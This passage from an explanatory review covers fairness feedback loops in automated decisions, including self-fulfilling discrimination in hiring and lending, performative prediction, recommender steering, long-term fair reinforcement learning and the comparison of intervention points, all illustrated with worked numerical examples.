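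The evidence from real people is less direct. Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped tweets in one of the two dialects and then said whether they would keep using the system. The robust method raised the share who said they would stay from 70% to 85% for African-American English and slightly lowered it for Standard American English. The researchers put these answers into their equation to simulate how the user base would change. They measured people's intentions but did not observe anyone leaving, and they assigned the dialects to the workers.

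The method can also treat bad data as a neglected group, because mislabelled examples and deliberate attacks produce high losses too. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not match the demographic groups known to suffer from historical bias.

### Self-fulfilling beliefs in hiring

People may also respond to a decision before anyone makes it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, consider workers who must decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who has trained. They see only each worker's group and an imperfect test result when they decide whom to promote.

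Let π be the share of a group that an employer believes has trained, and let φ be the chance of a particular test result for an untrained worker divided by its chance for a trained one. The employer gains x_q by promoting a trained worker and loses x_u by promoting an untrained one. Promotion is worthwhile when

x_q/x_u ≥ φ·(1 − π)/π

A lower π makes the right side larger, so the employer requires a better test result from a group it believes has less training.

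In an invented example, trained workers pass a test 40% of the time and get a borderline result 60% of the time. Untrained workers get a borderline result 30% of the time and otherwise fail. The employer loses twice as much from promoting an untrained worker as it gains from promoting a trained one, so it promotes anyone with at least a 2/3 chance of having trained. Training costs vary evenly across workers, from zero to the full value of the promotion.

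| | Employer believes 70% have trained | Employer believes 40% have trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a borderline worker has trained | 82% | 57% |
| Who gets promoted | Pass or borderline | Pass only |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 30% | 0% |
| Increase from training | 70 points | 40 points |
| Share who find training worthwhile | 70% | 40% |

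Both beliefs turn out to be correct. If employers hold the first about group A and the second about group B, their experience will confirm a difference between two groups that have identical abilities and costs. Collecting more data won't reveal a mistake, because their estimates are accurate.

Coate and Loury then add a rule that employers must promote both groups at the same rate. In the example, employers promote 79% of group A, and if group B makes up a tenth of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to promote 79% of group B too. One possible result is that employers hold both groups to the same standard and 70% of group B trains. Another is that employers still expect few of group B to train, and reach 79% by also promoting four in seven of those who fail the test. An untrained worker then has a 70% chance of promotion, so training adds only 30 percentage points and only 30% of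 group B trains. The stereotype persists, and fewer of group B train than before the rule.

Subsidizing training can work better. In the example, employers accept borderline results from a group once they expect at least half of it to have trained. A subsidy worth just over a tenth of the promotion's value would raise the share of group B that trains from 40% to above half. Employers would then accept borderline results from the group, and 70% of its members would find training worthwhile even after the subsidy ended.

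*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends this model to machine learning. Microsoft Research illustrates the paper with a university that admits students who score above 1400 on a test. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. The threshold turns away some qualified students in the first group, so fewer students in that group find it worthwhile to study. Fewer qualified applicants then score between 1200 and 1500, and the university raises its threshold to 1500. A separate rule for each group can solve this problem if the scores reveal exactly who is qualified. If they don't, separate rules can hurt a group that starts with few qualified members. In the model, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified helps the disadvantaged group in both cases.

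Field evidence suggests that a manager's beliefs can affect a worker's performance. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets, where a computer program set their schedules. The researchers measured each manager's bias by how quickly the manager associated North African names with words about incompetence. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, left earlier and scanned items more slowly, relative to the change for other cashiers. They earned an estimated 2.5% less as a result.

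Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well on average, but with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers. Glover and colleagues argue that this fits a firm that demands more from minority applicants because bias lowers their performance on the job. An audit that compared only average performance would miss both the higher hiring standard and the harm biased managers do to performance.

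Minority cashiers probably put in less effort because biased managers spoke to them less. This differs from Coate and Loury's explanation, since the cashiers' skills did not change from day to day. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) set up simple laboratory labour markets and produced discrimination based on beliefs about groups. Neither study tested whether an algorithm's hiring decisions discourage people from training.

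### How a loan price can cause a default

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the outcome loop in lending as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a hypothetical case, this loop could cause two identical groups to end up with different default rates.

In each group, 100 people borrow $10,000 for a year. Of these, 80 can repay up to $13,000, 10 can repay up to $12,000 and 10 cannot repay at all. Anyone who cannot pay the full amount owed pays nothing, and the lender charges just enough to get its money back.

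| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 10% | 20% |
| Amount due | $11,111 | $12,500 |
| Borrowers who repay | 90 | 80 |
| Actual default rate | 10% | 20% |

Both predictions are correct, and the lender recovers $1 million from each group. A prediction of 10% for group B would also have been correct. The tipping point is 16.7%, where the amount due reaches $12,000. Any initial prediction below that leads to a default rate of 10%, and any above it leads to 20%, so a lender that starts by predicting 17% for group B will never discover that the group is as safe as group A.

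Price can also affect who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which high interest rates are most likely to deter low-risk borrowers. If ten of the safest borrowers in group B went elsewhere, the default rate among the remaining 90 would be 22%, which would justify an even higher price.

Some prediction errors are only partly self-fulfilling. If each extra percentage point of predicted default raises actual default by only half a point, the loop gain is 0.5 and the error shrinks toward zero over successive rounds.

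### How recommenders shape the tastes they measure

A video platform learns what people like from what they watch, but they can only watch what it shows them. Suppose boys would click on a computing video 55% of the time and girls 45%. If the recommender shows people only videos they are more likely than not to click on, boys always see computing videos and girls never do. Suppose also that people's interests shift with what they see, so that each round moves their chance of clicking a tenth of the way toward 100% if they are shown computing videos and toward zero if they aren't. After ten rounds, the chance is 84.3% for boys and 15.7% for girls, and the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to about 69.

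If the platform instead used sampling, showing computing videos in proportion to interest, the averages would stay at 55% and 45%. As in the example of the photograph tags, always choosing the most likely option drives the groups apart.

The recommender also appears to improve. Its expected squared error in predicting a click on a computing video falls from 0.25 to 0.13, because the users have become more predictable. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes learning (fitting people as they are) from steering (changing people so that they are easier to predict). An accuracy figure reflects both, so a platform could mistake steering for better knowledge of its users.

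Advertising can work in a similar way. In their work on delayed impact, Liu and colleagues point out that an agency that advertises only to people who are already very interested can leave behind groups with lower average interest. They cite the computer advertisements of the 1980s, which targeted men and arguably contributed to the gender gap in computing. The example is plausible, but they did not measure how much the advertisements contributed.

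### Performative prediction and stable points

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model in use. Loops that also depend on the population's earlier state, such as the departure of users, need later extensions of it. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people respond to that model. A model is at a stable point if no other model would fit the data it produces better:

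θ_s = argmin over θ of Loss(θ, D(θ_s))

Retraining a model at a stable point returns the same model. In the loan example, predicting 10% for group A and 20% for group B is a stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts a success rate of 1/2 + θX. The actual rate is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the influence of the prediction. Retraining sets the new θ to μ + εθ. This is the recurrence from the first section with a loop gain of ε, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε).

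Suppose X marks two groups, and both μ and ε are 0.2. Without the model's influence, the groups would succeed 70% and 30% of the time. At the stable point θ is 0.25, so the model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions are correct. The feedback has widened the gap from 40 points to 50, but an auditor would find no error in the predictions. A model with θ = 1/3 would have a lower squared error because it makes the outcomes more predictable, but it would widen the actual gap to 53 points.

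For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is below 1. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β measures how strongly the direction of training responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

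*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when a model's influence is strong, a stable point may not exist or may be very hard to compute. But Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that suitably regularised retraining converges if part of the target, such as the real quality of an item, does not depend on the model. It converges to the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence. This could explain why retraining often settles in practice, but it does not guarantee that groups fare equally where it settles.

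A stable point can be unfair because its definition refers only to average loss on the current data, without comparing groups or including people who have left. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which group A starts with 70% of users and group B with 30%, and users move toward the group that the model serves better. The imbalance grows by 20% each round, so group B disappears in the sixth round, and the final model is perfectly accurate for everyone who remains.

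In the second example, nobody leaves. Applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Members of group A, who make up 70% of applicants, can inflate their scores much more than members of group B. Retraining raises the threshold to 0.625, which exactly cancels out group A's inflation. The model then classifies everyone in group A correctly, but only 88% of group B. All its errors are rejections of qualified people, and they affect nearly a quarter of group B's qualified applicants. Retraining doesn't lower the threshold again, because that would admit more unqualified people from group A than qualified people from group B.

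Jin and colleagues also show that some common fairness corrections, including penalties for unequal losses and the standard form of distributionally robust optimisation, can stop retraining from converging. Hashimoto and colleagues found their robust method stable in their own examples, so whether the method is safe to use depends on how people respond to the model. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, see these effects as an opportunity, because a policymaker who can influence a population can steer it toward equality (covered in the next section).

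### Why field evidence is scarce

The supermarket study measured a self-fulfilling effect in a real workplace, and Jabri's policing study found that patrols reduced some of the crimes the software predicted. The studies of loans' delayed impact and of users leaving combine real data with assumed or simulated responses. Perdomo and colleagues give the loan price and the recommender as examples and do not estimate the size of either effect.

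*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) explains why these responses are difficult to measure in lending. Standard credit datasets record what happened under one fixed approval rule, with no repeated applications, so they cannot show how people would respond to another rule. Testing rules that are likely to harm a group would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. The researchers instead built a simulator and assumed that groups facing repeated rejection would gradually stop applying.

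*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that a company can run before putting its model into use, to detect whether the model's predictions change outcomes. A lender, for example, could randomly offer discounts to applicants with the same predicted risk. If those who paid the full price defaulted more often, the price must have caused some of the defaults. In the invented loan market above, charging half of group B $11,111 would reduce defaults in that half from 20% to 10%, the same rate as in group A. The lender would learn that its original prediction had caused the whole difference between the groups by leading it to charge group B more.

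## Policies trained for equal outcomes over time

A lender that knows how its loans change borrowers can account for those changes when choosing loans. Researchers working on long-term fairness, which means equality between groups in outcomes over many rounds, try to train policies to do this. The agent learns to earn as much as it can while keeping the groups' outcomes close over the whole run.

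### Long-term fairness as a decision process

Most of this research uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts repeatedly. In lending, the state s is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as their group and credit score. The action a is approval or refusal, and the reward r(s, a) is the lender's expected profit. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the applicant's next state is s′, such as the chance that a score of 600 rises to 675 after a loan. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not earlier ones.

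Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, add ρ(s, a), the benefit to the applicant. In their lending example, ρ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The lender looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t·r(s_t, a_t)]

subject to |B_A(π) − B_B(π)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and E is the average over chance events such as defaults. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes each round count for less than the one before. B_A and B_B are the average benefits to each group:

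B_k(π) = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γ^t·ρ(s_t, a_t) | group k]

The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so B_k is group k's approval rate across all rounds. The tolerance ε is the largest gap allowed between the groups' long-run approval rates, so an ε of 0.1 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. This constraint is demographic parity over time. Restricting the averages to people who were qualified at the start gives a long-run version of equal opportunity.

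### Accepting a larger gap now

An invented example shows why the best policy may look unfair at first. Groups A and B each have 100 members, who apply in every round. Group A has 80 safe borrowers, whom the lender always approves. Group B has 40 safe borrowers, 40 with a 50% chance of repaying, and 20 whom the lender never approves. Anyone who repays becomes a safe borrower, and anyone who defaults cannot borrow again. If the lender refuses the 40 uncertain applicants, they pay down their debts, and 30 of them become safe borrowers by the second round.

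| Decision on the 40 uncertain applicants | Approval gap, round 1 | Approval gap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve them now | 0 points | 20 points |
| Make them wait | 40 points | 10 points |

Approving them now gives equal approval rates, but 20 of them default, and only 60 members of group B can borrow in round 2. Waiting leaves 70 able to borrow.

The discount factor γ determines which policy is fairer over time. If the round 2 gaps continue in every later round, the weighted average gap is 20γ for approving now and 40(1 − γ) + 10γ for waiting. At γ = 0.9, the gaps are 18 and 13 points, so waiting is fairer. At γ = 0.5, they are 10 and 25 points, so approving now is fairer. The gaps are equal at γ = 0.8.

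### Rules that are fair in only one round

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used simulations of bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention to test whether analysing a single round is enough. They built the simulations with Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, software components for simulating the long-run effects of automated decisions. The lending simulation had a fixed pool of applicants. According to Palit and colleagues, a lender that satisfied equal opportunity at each step harmed the disadvantaged group's long-run outcomes, while one that only maximised profit did not.

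This extends Liu and colleagues' finding that a fairness rule can lower a group's average credit score after one round. The simulations were deliberately simple, so they are evidence that a rule can fail over time, but not that it usually does.

### What each method must know in advance

If the lender knows every transition probability, it can calculate the best fair policy exactly. Wen and colleagues do this by solving for λ(s, a), the discounted share of cases in which an applicant is in state s and receives action a. The lender's total profit is proportional to Σ λ(s, a)·r(s, a). Each group's benefit is a similar weighted sum, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The solution gives the share of cases in each state that end in approval, and the policy uses that share as its approval probability for the state. Some problems have no deterministic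 solution, so the best fair policy may have to randomise. The method also requires a finite number of states and applicants who never change group.

Wen and colleagues used a search algorithm instead, because their simulated loan market had infinitely many states. They assumed that being refused a loan makes an applicant less able to repay later ones, perhaps because the applicant turns to more expensive credit. They set the tolerance at 0.1.

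| Lender's policy | Bank's reward | Long-run approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, with no fairness rule | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Demographic parity, ignoring how applicants change | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Demographic parity, accounting for how applicants change | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same approval probability for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from having a fairness rule at all. Accounting for how applicants change narrowed the gap by another 4 percentage points with almost no downside. Under equal opportunity, it narrowed the gap by only 1 point. The initial credit scores came from real data, but Wen and colleagues relied on intuition to set how much a refusal harms an applicant.

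Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others from one round to the next. They measure long-term unfairness as the effect of group membership on approval in a chosen later round, counting only the part that passes through features earlier decisions could have shaped. A separate short-term measure captures the direct use of group membership in each round. Training minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and both kinds of unfairness. The method then simulates how the trained model would change the population and retrains on the result, repeating until the model stops changing.

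They tested this on a simulation that began with 3,000 Taiwanese credit card customers and ran for four rounds:

| Model | Long-term gap, round 1 | Long-term gap, round 4 | Accuracy, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.038 | 0.433 | 81.6% |
| Demographic parity | 0.038 | 0.397 | 84.1% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.006 | 0.295 | 81.3% |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 0.064 | 0.003 | 68.7% |

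Their model began with the largest gap and ended with the smallest, as in the two-round example. It was also 13 points less accurate than the model with no fairness rule. The comparison favours their method because they gave it the exact rule that the simulation used to update people's features. They acknowledge that a causal graph learned from data could introduce further errors.

In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) drop the requirement to know how people change, and their agent learns this while making real decisions. The state is the whole population's mix of features, qualifications and groups, and the action is the choice of a classifier. Yin and colleagues track two running totals. Regret is how much worse the agent's decisions are than the best fair policy's, and distortion is how far its cumulative unfairness exceeds the limit.

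Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both totals grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, where an episode is a fixed number of rounds. With 100 times as many episodes, the limit on each total is about ten times as high, so the limit on the average per episode falls to a tenth. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes the population's state, that the way people respond doesn't change over time, and that their responses are a linear function of known features. They expect real systems to break some of these assumptions, so they also test a more flexible method that has no guarantee.

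Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a method, ELBERT, that aims to equalise a different quantity, the total benefit each group receives as a share of the total it was due. Suppose 100 members of group A qualify for a loan in each of two rounds, and 75 of them receive one each time. In group B, 20 qualify in the first round and all receive loans, but 180 qualify in the second and only 90 do. The average of the two rounds' approval rates is 75% for both groups. Over the two rounds together, however, group A received 150 of the 200 loans it was due (75%) and group B only 110 of 200 (55%), which is a 20-point gap under ELBERT. To calculate this gap, the lender must know how many of the people it refused were qualified.

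### Long-term fairness without the missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines the case where the lender lacks that information. If the lender measures equal opportunity only among the people it approved, the approval rate is 100% in both groups. The measured gap is then always zero, so an agent that learns from it has nothing to correct.

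The lender could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in these can also hide a gap. Take the gap in the share of each group able to repay. Write r for the share of a group that the lender refuses and e for the average amount by which it overestimates those people's chance of repaying. Then

measured gap = true gap + (r_A·e_A − r_B·e_B)

The lender might refuse 20% of group A and overestimate those applicants by 5 points, while refusing 60% of group B and overestimating them by 20. The error in the estimated gap between the groups would then be (0.2 × 5) − (0.6 × 20) = −11 points, so a true gap of 15 points would look like 4.

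Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, tries to keep the gap below 0.05 in every round, which is stricter than limiting the total. It penalises the measured gap when it exceeds half the tolerance. It also penalises the policy for refusing kinds of people it has rarely approved. The agent therefore keeps approving some applicants it would otherwise refuse, which improves its predictions about the rest.

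The team tested SELLF in three simulations based partly on real data. In the lending simulation, credit scores ran from 1 to 10, rising a point after repayment and falling a point after default. A repaid loan earned 0.2 and a default cost 0.8. In the bail simulation, the agent decided whether to release defendants before trial, and in the school simulation it chose students for a course that prepared them for Brazil's national exam. Each simulation used a different measure of fairness, so the gaps are comparable only within a column.

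| Method | Lending gap | Lending profit | Bail gap | School gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward only | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 630 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Fairness method that sees every outcome | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In lending, ELBERT did only slightly better than an agent with no fairness goal, because it could measure fairness only among approved applicants. SELLF nearly closed the lending gap, to 0.03 (0.05 in the paper's text) compared with ELBERT's 0.30, but earned about 60% less. No method came close to the target in the school simulation, where students' starting positions mattered more than the agent's choices.

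### Equal decisions or equal wealth

Palit and colleagues' simulator, Eutopia, tests whether equal decisions lead to equal wealth. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start wealthier. Repaying a loan increases the borrower's wealth. People apply for loans more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more loans, so early advantages tend to grow.

Palit and colleagues compared an ordinary learning agent with one that takes account of how its policy changes who applies. The ordinary agent ended up approving almost everyone in most tests. These are the results for the agent that anticipated people's responses, after 3,000 simulated episodes:

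| Agent's objective | Profit | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 million | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 million | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 million | 47 | 1.05 |

The equal opportunity agent soon approved creditworthy men and women at almost the same rate. Its penalty then fell to almost nothing, and it behaved much like the agent that maximised profit. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in an episode peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The wealth penalty, by contrast, continued to influence its agent because the wealth gap tended to reopen.

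The exact form of the objective also mattered. When the agent aimed to raise the poorer group's average wealth instead of reducing the gap, women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's, and the final gap was 3,082, larger than with no fairness goal. Some results also varied greatly between runs. An equal opportunity agent that focused on the worse-off group had an average wealth gap of 208, with a standard deviation of 1,329.

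In Eutopia, a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. This assumption makes equal wealth easier to achieve, because lending to people who are unlikely to repay can help a group but never harm it. In Liu and colleagues' model, such lending can harm the group. Equal approval rates can leave a wealth gap even without this assumption, but the estimated cost of closing the gap might depend on it.

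### The price of fairness over one round and many

In Eutopia, closing the wealth gap cost the lender about a third of its profit. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study how large such a cost can be in theory. They define the price of fairness as

1 − (highest profit with the fairness rule)/(highest profit without it)

and take its largest value over all possible populations. Their fairness rule limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions.

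Over one round, the lender can lose nearly all its profit (a price close to 1) even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, of whom 990 are too risky for any loan. The other ten are good borrowers in group A but too risky in group B, so the groups differ in only 1% of their members. Group A starts with a slightly higher average score, and the rule forbids any increase in the difference. Lending to the ten good borrowers would raise group A's average, and no sensible loan could raise group B's. The lender must therefore refuse everyone and loses all its profit.

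Over many rounds, the lender can invest in people, so Jabbari and Wang's policy lends to anyone whose score should rise on average, even if the loan loses money at first. Scores have a maximum, and members of both groups who keep succeeding eventually reach it. The early losses then become small compared with the later profits. In *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias*, Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023) similarly found that fairness and utility conflict over a short horizon but align over a long one, provided the agent knows how its decisions affect people.

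The proof that little is lost in the long run relies on strong assumptions. In the version where scores change after every loan, the policy keeps lending only to people who have repaid so far, and almost everyone worth lending to must repay. If group A has a 5-point advantage on a 100-point scale, these borrowers' chance of default must be below 5% divided by a large constant. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, borrowers who would benefit from a loan that loses the lender money had a 20–33% chance of default.

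Another version drops that assumption but makes many loans to each person before updating their score. For 100 rounds and the score changes in Liu and colleagues' simulations (+75 and −150), the number that guarantees the result is over 5,000 loans per person per update. Neither version helps people whose scores would fall on average after a loan, because the lender never chooses them. The fairness limit must be loose enough to allow any gap they cause.

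The simulation results are more encouraging than these conditions suggest. Jabbari and Wang followed a million simulated people for 100 steps, with chances of success that did not satisfy the strictest assumption. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit and one that required equal average scores at every step.

### When the model of people is wrong

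These results all depend on the model's assumptions about how people respond. In the two-round example, waiting worked because 30 of the 40 refused applicants became safe borrowers. If refusal drove them to expensive lenders and only 10 became safe, the second-round gap would be 30 points instead of 10, and approving them immediately would be fairer in both rounds. The lender could not tell from its first-round data which assumption was correct.

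Results from published simulations differ in a similar way. Maximising profit did not harm the disadvantaged group in D'Amour and colleagues' lending model, but it left a large wealth gap in Eutopia, where a group's applications depend on its wealth and past approvals. Dankloff and colleagues note in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* that most research considers only how decisions change applicants' qualifications, not how they change applications.

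Researchers have two main replies. One is to use real decisions to learn how people respond, as Yin and colleagues do, and to retrain when those responses change, as Valdrighi and colleagues suggest. The other is to use simulations to compare policies, not to predict outcomes. Palit and colleagues take this view of Eutopia and do not call it a universal recipe. A comparison is more convincing if the same policy does best under several plausible models, but the disagreement about profit maximisation shows that this may not happen.

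### Who bears the cost of learning

When an agent learns from real decisions, its mistakes harm the people who apply while it is learning. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) note in *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* that agents typically learn long-term fair policies through repeated online training, without knowing in advance how decisions change people. Yin and colleagues' guarantee limits the total unfairness but not how much of it falls on the earliest applicants. A refused applicant may gain nothing from a fairer policy years later, and Lee and colleagues warn that a temporary disadvantage may still count as unlawful discrimination.

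Wen and colleagues propose learning with a policy that is fair from the start. Their agent first gives every applicant the same chance of a loan, whatever their group or score. Once it has enough data, it switches to the best fair policy it can calculate. But the initial policy earned the bank the least in their simulation, and it lends to people who are likely to default. The learning phase can also be long, because halving the permitted gap quadruples the number of applicants it requires.

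A lender could instead explore only among uncertain cases, as Lee and colleagues propose. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a related version of SELLF that refused anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval under its policy and randomised among the rest. In the lending simulation, this version had a gap of 0.05 and a profit of 326, compared with a profit of 246 for the original. Limited exploration can be enough, at least in a simple simulated population.

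Another safeguard is to limit the gap in every round as well as over time, as Hu and Zhang do in their objective. The per-round limit protects today's applicants, but it can exclude the policy that does best later. In the two-round example, a limit of 30 points per round would rule out waiting and leave a larger gap in the second round.

### Choosing which outcome counts

Even with a perfect model, someone has to decide what should be equal across groups, and when. In Eutopia, aiming for equal approval rates gave very different results from aiming for equal wealth. In the two-round example, changing the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 reverses the choice, although the discount factor may look like a technical setting. Averages can also hide inequality within a group. With the equal opportunity objectives in Eutopia, 15 to 26% of each group never received a loan.

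*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) describes an agent that learns several policies with different balances between performance and fairness, so that stakeholders can compare them before choosing one. In tests on hiring and fraud detection, neither fairness between groups nor fairness between individuals guaranteed the other. Comparing the policies makes such conflicts visible. The method does not determine who chooses, and a lender that chooses alone may give its own profit more weight than its applicants would.

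## Comparing the points at which to intervene

A lender that wants to narrow the gap between two groups can collect better records, change its approval threshold or control which new cases enter its training data. Each option corrects a different part of the loop, called an intervention point. The main intervention points are perception, data, model, decision rule, objective and update (the step that turns the agent's latest results into its next model or memory).

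### What a sound comparison needs

Few studies test different corrections in the same loop, from the same starting disparity, at a similar cost and over many rounds, though researchers need all four conditions to find out which correction works best.

Most comparisons cover only one round of decisions. They usually sort corrections into pre-processing, which changes the training data, in-processing, which changes how the model learns, and post-processing, which changes its outputs. Their results conflict. In one example from *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), reweighting the training data was enough to make a model almost fair, while post-processing gave inconsistent results. But *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the predicted condition is more common. Reweighting may help when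 the records undercount a group's true cases. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) under-represented a minority group in the training data and found that post-processing served that group less well than in-processing. *FairSelect* (2026) found that combining corrections generally narrowed gaps more than using a single one on synthetic and clinical data, but several methods made the predictions much less accurate.

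The interventions also differ in how much work they take. According to *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), post-processing is relatively easy to try, because engineers can leave the model alone and compare its results with and without the correction. Pre-processing tends to require a detailed understanding of the model and its features. A data correction that narrows the gap only slightly more than a new threshold could therefore not be worth the extra work. However, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) warns that some legal frameworks might treat separate thresholds for each group as discrimination.

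### How the loop gain changes the answer

The recurrence from the first section, d(t+1) = g·d(t) + b, shows why no single correction is always best. Suppose the loop gain g is 0.9, each round adds b = 1 point of new disparity, and the gap has settled at 10 points. The table shows the gap after each of three corrections.

| Correction | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
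| Reset the gap to zero once | 1.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Halve b | 9.5 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Cut g to 0.8 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5 |

Researchers who stopped a study after five rounds would recommend the reset, even though its effect doesn't last. At round 10, the gap is still smaller with the reset than with halving b. The total gap over all rounds also stays smaller with the reset until about round 25, which is more than six years for a lender that retrains each quarter.

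Repeating the reset makes it much more useful. Resetting every ten rounds would keep the average gap at about 3.5 points, lower than the final level under either of the other corrections. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* similarly suggests, based on a lending simulation, that one-time corrections may not be enough and that lenders may need to recalibrate periodically.

Whether it is better to reduce b or g depends on the size of g. At g = 0.9, a 10% cut in g lowers the final gap from 10 to 5.3, while a 10% cut in b lowers it only to 9. At g = 0.3, the cut in g lowers the final gap by 4% and the cut in b lowers it by 10%. The two are about equally effective when g is near 0.5. Rahman and colleagues' data on LLM agents implied a gain of 0.53 for computer use, so preventing first mistakes and improving recovery would help about equally there. The implied gain for software engineering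 was 0.37, so preventing first mistakes would help almost twice as much. These comparisons assume equal percentage cuts, which may not be equally easy to make.

When g is above 1, only reducing g can stop the gap from growing. If g is 1.1 and the gap starts at zero, halving b from 1 to 0.5 delays the gap from reaching 16 points until round 15 instead of round 10. The delay is longer for gaps above 16 points, but never much more than seven rounds.

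### Corrections that respond to the gap

Engineers often control a system by measuring how far it is from a target and correcting it in proportion. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how a recommender can do this for groups of creators. Each group has a target for the exposure it should receive by the end of a period. If the group falls behind schedule, the recommender raises the ranking scores of its items:

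adjusted score = relevance + γ·max(0, planned exposure so far − actual exposure so far)

Suppose a group should receive 100 of the next 1,000 places. If it has received only 30 after 500 places, it is 20 behind, and each of its items gets a boost of 20γ. The boost disappears once the group catches up. This method reduces relevance less than enforcing the target at every moment, because the group can catch up when its items are in demand. Sports creators, for example, could gain most of their exposure at weekends.

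The same idea applies to the recurrence. If a correction removes a share k of the measured gap in every round, then

d(t+1) = (g − k)·d(t) + b

With k = 0.1, the loop gain falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Even a correction to the decision rule can therefore reduce the loop gain, if it operates in every round. It doesn't remove the gap completely, because the correction shrinks as the gap does. The correction also depends on measuring the gap accurately. A lender that checks equal opportunity only among approved applicants always measures a gap of zero, so its controller would do nothing.

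Two corrections at the same point can have very different effects. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform recommends one creator to each of its 210 users. Creator 1 appeals to the 200 users in two large groups, Creator 2 appeals mainly to the other 10, and Creator 3 appeals to almost nobody. Creators tend to leave if they reach fewer than about 10% of users. If the platform recommends each user's favourite, Creator 2 reaches only 10 users and probably leaves. The small group's satisfaction then falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

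The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum audience. If each must reach 25 users, the platform has to recommend Creator 3 to 25 people who don't want it, and total satisfaction falls by about 16% in the current round. It could instead guarantee each creator an audience in proportion to the demand for their work. This also keeps Creator 2, but total satisfaction falls by only about 4%. The second rule is better here, but it might not be if Creator 3 were the only source of a particular viewpoint. De Pasquale's group concludes that no single fairness intervention is best in every system.

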